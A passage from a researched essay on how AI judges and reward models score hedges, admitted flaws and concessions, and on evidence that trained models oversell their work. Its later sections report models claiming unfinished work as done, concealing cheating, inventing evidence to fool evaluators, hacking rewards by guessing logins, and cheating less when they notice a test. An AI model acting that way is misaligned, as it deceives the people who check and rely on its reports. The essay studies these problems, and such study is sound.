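| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

The smallest judge marked more than half of the hedged right answers as wrong, even though it was given the reference answer. Its accuracy on wrong answers rose because it was more likely to mark any hedged answer wrong. The larger Llama model's accuracy changed much less. Size or general ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o lost 19 points on right answers while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient toward hedges.

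Llama-3-70B was less steady when it had to choose between two answers. In another part of EMBER, where judges compared a correct response to an instruction with an incorrect one, Llama-3-70B picked the correct response 88.5 percent of the time when neither was hedged and 72.0 percent when only the correct one was.

The researchers then had the same judge compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6 percent of the comparisons, but only 22.8 percent after the researchers added hedges to its answers. This reversal probably overstates the bias, because many of the pairs may have contained two good answers, and the ideal order puts a direct right answer above a hedged one. Still, a developer using this judge to choose between the two models would have picked the weaker one because of a few added words.

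### Judges tested in 2026

Newer tests suggest that strong judges are harder to sway. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges and reward models for twelve kinds of bias, using a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. To test for assertiveness bias, they took pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one, then had a language model rewrite the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. They counted how many of a grader's originally correct verdicts flipped.

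Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9 percent of its correct verdicts, the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.3 and 11.6 percent, and GPT-3.5-turbo changed 35.3 percent. Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, did worst, changing 68.4 percent. Across the benchmark, general models prompted to judge were more robust than models trained for the job. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger models.

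The list also includes Skywork-Llama-8B, which changed only 6.3 percent of its verdicts here but lost 27.1 points in the other study. One likely reason is the length of the answers. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes up most of a one-line answer, while a long response with a changed tone still has plenty of other material for the reward model to score. The rewriting also made the worse response more confident and the better one less confident. The earlier studies suggest that adding confident words to a plain answer often lowers its score, which would partly offset the effect of weakening the better response.

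The benchmark's construction may also inflate the strong judges' scores. After the rewriting, the researchers kept only the pairs for which another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the response that humans had originally preferred, which left 351 of 500 pairs for assertiveness. This filter removes pairs in which the rewriting damaged the better response, but it also removes pairs in which the change of tone led Gemini to the wrong choice and might have done the same to similar judges.

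Graders with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often rewriting changes their verdicts, and for a developer these differences matter more than the average. On the original assertiveness pairs, Skywork-Llama-8B was correct 86.0 percent of the time and one of the Allen Institute's reward models 84.1 percent. After the rewriting, the Allen Institute model changed more than three times as many of its correct verdicts as Skywork-Llama-8B did.

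### Whether people penalize doubt

If people also mark down hedges, reward models may be learning that preference from them. The two 2024 studies that looked at whether people do this disagree. *Relying on the Unreliable* searched the preference datasets behind the OpenAssistant reward model for expressions of doubt and found them in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. The difference is small but statistically significant, and in direct comparisons, texts with doubt won 9 percent less often than plain ones.

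EMBER, on the other hand, found almost no effect on people. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers as correct or incorrect. They were right 87.3 percent of the time for both plain and confident answers, and 87.0 percent for hedged ones. With only 100 answers, the study could have missed a bias of a few points, but not one as large as the smallest AI judge's 47-point drop.

The wording of the question may explain much of this disagreement. EMBER asked whether an answer was correct, and expressing doubt doesn't change whether it is. The preference datasets record which of two texts someone chose, and a person can reasonably prefer "Canberra" to "I think it's Canberra" while agreeing that both are correct. A small preference for the unhedged answer is consistent with the ideal order, as long as it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

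The annotators in EMBER also had a reference answer, so they didn't need the hedge as a clue. People without a reference answer do use the hedge. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 participants saw obscure questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply. They chose to rely on the reply about 90 percent of the time when it began confidently or plainly, and to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time when it began with doubt. Neither study varied the question and the reference answer separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

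Hedges also don't appear at random in the preference data. Models hedge more often when they are wrong, so people may have rejected some hedged texts for their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when language models hedged without being asked to, their answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged answers. A rater who knows nothing about a subject would therefore do better than chance by marking down hedged answers.

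A hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, though. In the same study, about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Training can also destroy this evidence. If raters score hedged answers lower because those answers are more often wrong, the model can raise its score by dropping the hedge without fixing the error.

The reward model tests compared the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, so errors in the hedged texts can't explain their results. The AI judges in EMBER had the same reference answers as the human markers, so a missing reference answer can't explain the judges' results either. At least in that test, the judges added a bias that the human markers didn't show.

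### When a hedge deserves a penalty

There is also a case for penalizing hedges on purpose. Suppose a grader deducts points for false statements but not for vague ones. A model that can't tell whether a car is red or orange can avoid the deduction by writing "red or possibly orange". It can also write this when the car is plainly red but the model hasn't looked carefully. An answer with enough hedges contains no errors but gives the reader very little information.

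*ClaimDiff-RL*, a method for training models to caption images, uses an AI judge that sees the image and compares the model's caption with a reference caption, one claim at a time. The judge is instructed to count a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the question, and to accept the hedge if the image really is ambiguous.

The other defense is the penalty for excess hedges, a simple word count applied after the judge has finished:

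$$R_{\text{new}} = R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - m)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward so far, $n$ is the number of hedging expressions in the caption, and $m$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption with two hedges keeps its whole reward. The list of hedging expressions includes words such as "perhaps" and "seems", approximations such as "about" and "around", phrases such as "hard to tell", and alternatives such as "red or orange".

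The penalty reduced the trained model's hedging as intended, from 1.75 to 0.89 hedging expressions per 100 words. Accuracy changed little on a test set of 160 images. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the model's captions had 0.52 more errors than the reference captions when it was trained without the penalty, and 0.68 more when it was trained with it. The penalty made the captions more direct, but there is no clear sign that it made them more accurate.

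The judge's rule is the better one to copy for other tasks, but it needs a grader that can tell when doubt is justified. A grader can check a claim about an image by looking at the image, but for a congestion charge it would have to know how well the evidence supports an 18 percent forecast. The word count doesn't require that knowledge, so it is easy to apply to any task, including those where it does harm. The hedged version of the congestion argument contains "probably", "might", "roughly" and "could", and is too short to be allowed any hedges without penalty, so it would lose about a third of its reward. Some of those words add nothing, but "roughly 18 percent" describes a traffic forecast more accurately than "18 percent".

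A grader's definition of hedging also matters. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable AI judges are, has a judge rate the amount of hedging in a response on a five-point scale. It counts phrases such as "one limitation" and "this doesn't account for" as hedging, though they often introduce a specific flaw. A response with no caveats rates 1, and one with a single minor caveat rates 2. The scale is a reasonable measure of how firmly a response argues for its position. But if a developer subtracted the rating from the reward, the congestion argument that mentions its single study would score below the one that omits it.

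## How reviewers treat an argument that names its own flaws

Hedging experiments can't show how a grader responds when an author names a specific flaw, such as the congestion argument's reliance on a single study. Scientific peer review comes closer, because authors routinely describe the limits of their own work and reviewers can see those admissions when they score the paper.

### What authors put in a limitations section

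The ACL, the main association for research on language technology, requires a limitations section in its conference papers. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, encourages authors to state the limitations of their work and tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about them. A reviewer can follow this rule and still mark a paper down for the flaw itself, so in the earlier notation, the rule is meant to set $c$ to zero but does not change $L$.

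Many authors apparently still expect admitting weaknesses to hurt them. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) draw on earlier research to describe authors who present minor weaknesses and avoid deeper ones because they fear rejection. They also used a language model to collect the limitations of 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023. On average, each paper contained six or seven, and its public reviews added ten to twelve more.

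That gap doesn't measure concealment, because authors may have overlooked some of these flaws and may think the reviewers were wrong about others. A reviewer usually can't tell why an author didn't mention a flaw, just as investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

AI reviewers rely heavily on the limitations that authors admit. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared the limitations stated in 500 papers with those raised in human and AI reviews. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. Three open models also repeated the stated limitations more often than human reviewers did.

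One of the papers, on a training technique called NEFTune, acknowledged that it relied on one main benchmark, included little testing on larger models, used fixed settings for most runs and couldn't fully explain why the technique worked. The AI review listed the same four points as weaknesses.

An author could exploit this habit by admitting only flaws that are trivial or easy to fix. For example, the author could mention that the paper lacks an experiment on some dataset, run it after the submission deadline, and have the result ready when the reviewer asks. Ye and colleagues warn that an AI review could list such minor points as the paper's main weaknesses and so lean toward acceptance.

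They measured how much the reviews overlapped with the limitations the authors had stated, but didn't test whether stating those limitations changed the ratings or drew attention away from something worse. Some of the gap in overlap may also reflect good practice by the human reviewers, who have little reason to repeat what the authors have already said and may be following instructions not to penalize authors for admitting limitations.

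### What a stated limitation does to the score

A newer experiment, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), did measure scores. Guo had a language model mark every passage in 21 papers that admitted a weakness in the work, including failed experiments and caveats about scope. A second model filtered out passages that weren't admissions. Guo deleted the remaining passages, a median of 1,300 characters per paper, and made a comparison copy of each paper by deleting a similar amount of neutral background text. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then estimated each copy's percentile rank among all submissions.

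Deleting the papers' limitations did not improve their estimated rank. Compared with deleting background text, it lowered the rank by 1.1 percentile points on average for the two GPT models and by 1.4 for Claude. Both differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent intervals extend to a gain of 0.1 points with the GPT models and 0.8 with Claude. Claude accepted the same four papers either way.

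By the earlier formulas, silence and disclosure earn the same when $(1-p)L$ equals $b$ and the grader doesn't penalize the admission itself. For a scientific paper, $p$ may be high even without a limitations section, because a careful reader can see from the methods and results where the work is weak. Newer AI reviewers also list more flaws. In a separate test, Guo had reviews rewritten in a neutral format. Those by Claude Opus 5.5 contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, released about seven months earlier. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the papers, it judged that the text supported 83 percent of those from Opus 5.5 and 87 percent of those from Opus 4.6.

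Some AI reviewers also seem to give credit for candor. From Opus 5 on, Claude models listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50 to 67 percent of their reviews, up from 18 percent for Opus 4.6. These mentions may not raise the score, but they suggest that $b$ isn't zero.

The stated limitations may also have been ones that do little harm to a paper's reviews. Across reviews by four models, limited scope came up 6 to 27 percentage points more often in favorable reviews than in unfavorable ones. Problems with the evaluation method came up 13 to 20 points more often in unfavorable reviews. An author who wants a favorable review is probably better off admitting to a narrow scope than to a faulty evaluation. Guo's experiment could only remove limitations that authors had chosen to include, so it didn't test how admitting the others would affect reviews.

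It also provides little evidence about arguments whose flaws readers can't detect from the text. A reviewer can see from a paper's results that the sample is small, but nothing in the version of the congestion argument that admits no flaws shows that the 18 percent figure comes from one study.

Vague doubt still lowers scores in peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style without changing their content. In one passage, the doubtful version changed "is challenging" to "appears challenging". All six AI reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the doubtful one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest preference, accepted only the confident version for 21.0 percent of the papers and only the doubtful version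 for 2.8 percent.

The researchers then added hedges to the confident versions, which lowered the scores from all three reviewers they tried. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

AI reviewers may punish hedges but not specific admissions. However, the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain their results. The doubtful papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, while Guo deleted only a few paragraphs. Guo's reviewers were also newer models. A cleaner test would give the same reviewer the same flaw twice, once as a hedge and once as a specific admission, as in the hedged and disclosed versions of the congestion argument.

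AI reviewers may also give lower scores to papers with negative subject matter. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared papers about models' failings, such as fairness risks, with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. Three AI reviewers scored the papers about failings lower. Those papers criticize models rather than their own arguments, so this is at most a hint of how AI reviewers treat a disclosed weakness.

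### Concessions that don't change minds

A scientific reviewer is supposed to judge whether the work is sound. People who compare two answers to train a reward model may instead pick the one that convinced them, so it matters whether admitting weaknesses makes an argument more or less persuasive.

Teachers of rhetoric have long recommended concessions because they think giving up a small point makes a speaker look fair. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, tested this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a point to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers paired winning comments with losing ones on similar topics and looked for places where the commenter agreed with something the other person had said and then disagreed, as in "You are right, but".

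Concessions were about equally common in winning and losing comments. Human annotators labeled 262 in winning comments and 314 in losing ones, but the losing comments also contained more of the connecting words, such as "but" and "however", that the annotators classified. Winning comments had about 42 percent of those words and 45 percent of the concessions. Concessions were significantly less frequent in winning comments in one of the three labeled samples, and the other two showed no significant difference.

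Musi and colleagues suggest that the forum's rules explain the result. Everyone there is expected to be charitable, so readers may treat "I see your point" as a formality. Outside annotators labeled some comments on Yahoo News articles as persuasive, and a classifier found concessions in 49 percent of those comments and 33 percent of the others. The classifier made many mistakes, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the difference is real, people outside an argument, as most graders are, may give credit for concessions that don't change the mind of the person in it.

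How an author responds to an objection after raising it seems to matter more. Musi and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Wolfe, Britt and Butler, in which readers rated texts higher, agreed with them more and thought better of the author when the texts presented an opposing argument and rebutted it. Conceding a point before the rebuttal didn't make the argument seem any better.

The model could answer the objection about relying on foreign evidence if it had found a second study from a city with similar buses and commuting patterns. With only one study, it can raise the objection but can't answer it. A grader that shares these readers' tastes would teach the model to mention the weaknesses it can answer and leave out the ones it can't, which are usually the ones the council most needs to know about.

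### Giving up the claim

Dropping the claim altogether hurts persuasion far more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then chat with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for one of two answers. Sometimes the assigned answer was false. When a participant disagreed at the start, the model persuaded them 71 percent of the time if it held its position and 8 percent of the time if it conceded.

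The models conceded in only 4 percent of conversations, almost always when their assigned answer was wrong. They conceded in just one of the 1,467 conversations in which they argued for the correct answer. Nearly half of the concessions came from a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Models had to argue that it would reach half of its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine, and they conceded 54 percent of the time.

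The drop from 71 to 8 percent probably overstates how much a concession reduces persuasion. Models conceded more often when the participant pushed back or the false answer was hard to defend, and many of those conversations would have failed to persuade anyway. But a grader that scores only persuasion would still give almost no reward to conversations with a concession, and training would make them rarer. Nearly every concession corrected a falsehood, so the model would learn not to correct itself.

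GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the last of the four experiments, shows how such a model might behave. It conceded in none of its 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it defended false answers to the same questions. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84 percent of the conversations where it argued for a falsehood, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 may simply be better at following instructions. They didn't train either model to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show that a persuasion reward caused the change.

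Admitting a weakness is different from conceding. A model can admit that the congestion argument relies on a single study and still recommend the charge. Conceding would mean telling the council that the charge is a bad idea. The experiments didn't measure how often models admitted a weakness without giving up the claim. The closest measure is a separate label for acknowledging the participant's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that". Models did this in about half of the conversations. Acknowledgment was associated with failure, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the model's other tactics and the participant's resistance.

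Flattery and misleading statements, by contrast, were still correlated with success after the same adjustment. Training on a persuasion score would reinforce both tactics even if neither causes the success.

A persuasion score also measures the wrong outcome for the council. Suppose a member reads that the 18 percent figure comes from another city and decides to start with a six-month trial. The disclosure helped the member make a better decision, but a grader that counts agreement with the recommendation would record a failure.

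### Scoring a flaw in parts

Graders could avoid some of these problems by scoring the flaw, the wording and the disclosure separately. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, developed a detailed rubric for rating critiques of arguments. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, and people with expertise in such arguments rated each critique by hand. The critics were not assessing their own arguments, but most of the rubric applies equally well to a flaw that an author points out in their own work.

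*Centrality*, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the argument would fail if the claims under attack were false. *Strength* measures how well the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the argument. It is near zero when a strong critique targets a side remark or a weak one targets the main premise.

*Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true, and *dead weight* is the share that contributes nothing. Because the rubric rates these separately from strength, a critique with one excellent point and nine bad ones gets the same strength and centrality ratings as the excellent point alone, but a lower correctness rating. The rubric also includes ratings for clarity and for whether the critique sticks to one issue, and a holistic score.

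A critique that gives the same reasons gets the same strength score whether it says that a claim "is wrong" or "may not hold". Tone can affect correctness, since a flat assertion is false if the evidence supports only a possibility. This scoring is nearly the opposite of how the reward models in the hedging experiments behaved.

Generic objections score near zero too. "The position does not justify its claims" applies to almost any argument, so the critic needs to say which claim is unjustified and why. Raters also give little credit for an objection that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would make the argument obviously knows it. In Cooper and colleagues' example, someone recommends a policy for one advantage, and a critic replies only that it could have other downsides.

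A critic also adds nothing by repeating a flaw already admitted in the argument, such as the congestion argument's reliance on a single study. Under this rubric, an AI reviewer that copied its objections from the limitations section would score very low. But the flaw is still in the argument, so a grader scoring the argument should deduct for it, but only once.

Even experts find it hard to decide which objections an author has already taken into account. One text in the dataset proposes ethnic quotas for residential districts, enforced by moving households if necessary. A critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters scored the strength of this critique from 0.20 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone could propose forced relocation without having considered that right. After seven or eight hours of discussion, this was one of three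 large disagreements that remained in a test set.

### The congestion charge under two rubrics

Suppose a developer adapts this approach to the congestion argument and deducts ten times the product of centrality and strength. The 18 percent forecast is important, but the argument also depends on revenue for buses, so the grader sets centrality at 0.6. Evidence from one other city is weak but not worthless, so the grader sets strength at 0.5. The deduction is $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 3$ points, the value of $L$ used earlier.

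The rubric also has a candor item that restores 80 percent of the deduction for any weakness the answer itself names, which is 2.4 points here. That 80 percent is within the range of 70 to 100 percent worked out earlier for a grader that finds three in ten hidden flaws.

For comparison, a grader that gives only an overall score also finds the hidden flaw three times in ten, and it takes off half a point for a hesitant tone. All of these numbers are invented.

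| Version | Single overall score | Split rubric: case | Split rubric: candor | Split rubric: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Hedged | 8.6 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Names the single study | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 9.4 |

The most useful version ranks last under the single score but first under the split rubric, though by only 0.3 points. The hedged version scores the same as the silent one because its "probably" and "might" neither reveal a flaw nor lose points, so the grader doesn't need a separate penalty for hedging.

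Splitting the score doesn't achieve this by itself. Training usually adds the items back into one number, and if the candor item were worth only 1 point, the version that names the study would total 8 and again score below the version that doesn't mention it. But splitting the score does let developers see whether a model's reward is rising because its arguments are improving or because it is earning more points for candor.

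### Boilerplate, decoys and how to check for them

A more obvious candor item would give a fixed 2.4 points to any answer that acknowledges its limitations. Models could earn those points without revealing anything. The silent version would only need to add a closing sentence such as "As with any forecast, results may vary, and further research is needed."

The next table compares this simple item with the refund from the split rubric, assuming the grader checks each admission before giving credit for it. In every row except the first, the answer still hides the single study.

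| What the answer admits | Fixed 2.4 points for any admission | Checked refund |
|---|---|---|
| The single study | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| "Results may vary" | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| The 18 percent is a rounded figure | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| A flaw that doesn't exist | 11.5 | 8.1 |

With the fixed item, all three empty admissions score at least 2 points higher than the honest one, and they also score higher than a flawless argument, which gets 10. Training on these scores would teach the model to fill its answers with disclaimers and leave out the single study.

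Graders can avoid rewarding boilerplate by checking whether an admitted weakness is specific to the argument. If the sentence would fit just as well in an argument for rent control or a new stadium, it doesn't describe a weakness in this one and gets no credit. Cooper and colleagues' rules on generic and priced-in objections already work this way.

The rounding caveat passes that check because it concerns a particular number in this argument, and it may well be true, but it is unimportant. If rounding justifies a deduction of 0.1 points and disclosing it restores 0.08, the model gains nothing by mentioning it. A fixed bonus gives the same credit for disclosing a rounded figure as for disclosing a missing study, which encourages the trivial disclosures that Ye and colleagues worried about.

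For the last row, the grader needs to check that the admitted flaw is real. Suppose the model claims that its study covered only weekdays when it covered the whole week. The grader can open the study, refuse to give points back for the admission and, in this example, take off a point for the false statement. Without this check, a model could invent specific, serious-sounding flaws at no risk.

AI judges can accept a specific, confident but mistaken account of an argument's flaw, even when the text is short. In one argument from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, a moral duty is supposed to follow from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The hidden moral claim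 is in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0 to 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

GPT-5 did best among the models tested, but a second human rater agreed more closely with the main rater. On the critiques both people rated, the average discrepancy from the main rater's ratings was 0.139 for the second person and 0.208 for GPT-5. The models were from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

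The three checks don't prevent a model from using a decoy, a real but minor weakness that draws attention away from a serious one. Suppose the congestion argument has a second flaw worth half a point, such as an outdated bus fare. An answer that names both flaws scores $10 - 3.5 + 2.8 = 9.3$. An answer that names only the bus fare loses 0.1 points for it after the refund and an average of 0.9 for the hidden study, so it averages 9.0. But if the grader takes the bus fare as the argument's main weakness and looks less carefully for others, its chance of finding the study might fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The decoy answer would then average 9.6 and score higher than full disclosure.

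No experiment has yet measured how much a decoy lowers that chance. If limitations sections distracted AI reviewers from worse problems, deleting the sections should lower a paper's score. Scores did fall slightly in Guo's test, but this could also be because the reviewers had given credit for honesty, or because of random variation.

Guo's method also suggests a defense. A grader could first look for weaknesses in a copy of the answer with the admissions removed, and only then read the admissions, so that they can't influence that search. For the congestion argument, the grader would also need the model's search results, since the edited answer contains no sign of the single study.

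Importance is the hardest of these properties to judge. Four leading models reviewed a paper that won an award at a 2026 conference. All four noticed the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Guo concludes that AI reviewers are better suited to finding problems than to weighing them. This is another reason to make the refund a share of the deduction instead of a fixed amount.

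## Signs that trained models oversell their work

A grader that misses hidden flaws gives a model a reason to conceal them. This incentive alone doesn't prove that training has had that effect, and a model can also leave out a flaw by mistake or for reasons unrelated to its grades. So we have to look at how trained models report on their own work.

### Flaws that models admit only when asked

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on overselling, worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave them large jobs that a program can't easily check, and often let them run unattended for long periods. The models regularly skipped parts of a job, reported it as finished and played down problems. He almost never saw one say that it might have done a job badly.

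In one case, Greenblatt had models build a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. In the first version, the questions gave away an intermediate step. When he asked to see the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately. Another time, a model merged several solutions to a task and described how they differed, without making clear that one of them cheated. He spent time tuning the result before he found out, and the model confirmed the cheating as soon as he asked.

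Some reports included a limitations section, which might mention missing work but usually didn't make clear that the model had skipped it or had used an approach it knew didn't work. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, models sometimes replied that it didn't need fixing because it was a documented limitation. A grader that gave credit for any admission would reward both habits.

The reviewers, separate copies of the model, caught many simple problems. But Greenblatt found that a write-up could persuade them that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Their ratings sometimes had little to do with actual progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. A developer who used such ratings as a training score would reward the cheating.

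This is one expert's experience, with no systematic count and no comparison group. Greenblatt says his tasks probably make the problem more common and easier to see than in typical use, and some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells less. Other users have described similar behavior, though. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to *Fortune*. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. It reported that it had done all 80 but had opened only 11. The tests with unread files in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* showed the same pattern.

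Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. In his view, models learn to seek the appearance of success by picking up various habits that scored well, without deliberately planning to deceive. This fits the earlier formulas, in which staying silent about a hidden flaw scores best when the grader has little chance $p$ of finding it. He saw overselling mainly on hard-to-check tasks. But these tasks also tend to be hard to do, so a model that couldn't see its own mistakes would produce much the same pattern.

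### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more controlled evidence because it compares the same models before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, the model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

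In a programming task, the model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot study in which human evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged whether the models' outputs were correct, without knowing whether each output came from before or after the training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. All earned more for correct judgments.

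The training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Approval of all outputs | Evaluators' errors | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
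| Reading, ChatbotArena reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The trained reading models picked out favorable evidence or invented it and made consistent arguments for false answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

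The earlier calculations treated $p$ as fixed, but in this experiment training lowered it. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators rejected 59.0 percent of the wrong reading answers before training and 34.9 percent afterwards. If we treat each rejection as a flaw found and keep $L = 3$, the bonus needed to make disclosure worthwhile rises from about 1.2 points to almost 2. A bonus set at the start of training and never changed could therefore become too small.

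Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and gave their evaluators little time. They also didn't count how often the models admitted weaknesses. Their study shows that training on imperfect grades can make errors harder to find, which is related to concealment but not quite the same. This effect can also be hard to detect by examining the model's internals. A method that had almost perfectly identified a model with planted bad behavior did no better than chance on these models.

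Faulty rewards also occur in the training of leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so the model could earn reward by guessing one. Anthropic then built new tasks that didn't have this fault in training, and Mythos 5.1 tried to guess a login in every run. So did every other Claude model in the test, which makes it hard to tell how much of the habit came from the faulty tasks. Anthropic estimated that about half of its training environments for using a computer through a graphical interface rewarded hacking or made it possible.

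The same system card shows that models reason about how their work will be graded even when the prompt doesn't mention a grader. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 did this in most of its long coding episodes, and the rate changed little during training. Anthropic doesn't think this reasoning usually leads the model to exploit the grader. Still, a model that reasons about what a grader will check is well placed to predict which flaws the grader would miss.

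### Fewer false reports, similar omissions

System cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models, now include some measurements of how honestly models describe their own work. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to look for cases where the model's final report contradicted its actions. On tasks that all the compared models had trained on, the classifier flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates for newer models were between 0.16 and 0.30 percent, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18 percent.

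Another test supports the same conclusion. Digital Applied's (2026) review of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 percent for Fable 5.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.46 percent on one measure and 65.2 percent on the other. Because these results differ so much, we can't treat either figure as the rate at which the model misreports its work in ordinary use. But later models did better on both measures, which is reasonable evidence that outright false reports have become rarer.

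Omissions are harder to measure. The classifier flags only clear contradictions, so a report that leaves out a serious flaw can pass if everything in it is true. Anthropic looked for omissions in a separate audit. One model put the model under test through about 4,100 simulated investigations, and another scored the results. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. But it scored about the same as other recent models on the two measures closest to concealment: failing to mention facts the user would clearly find important, and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behavior.

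We would expect this result if graders had become better at catching false statements but not at noticing what a report leaves out, though other changes in training could also explain it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the audit had limited coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together, the settings where Greenblatt saw the most trouble.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of outside testing of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, but it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. In some runs it gave a false account of the numbers in its own code, convincingly enough that the tester at first suspected the grader of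 wrongly flagging honest work. The tester calls all of these results very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also behaved differently when told it was being tested. In one task, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

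If awareness of a test changes cheating this much, it could change honest reporting too. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, so we don't know how far its good audit scores carry over to ordinary work.

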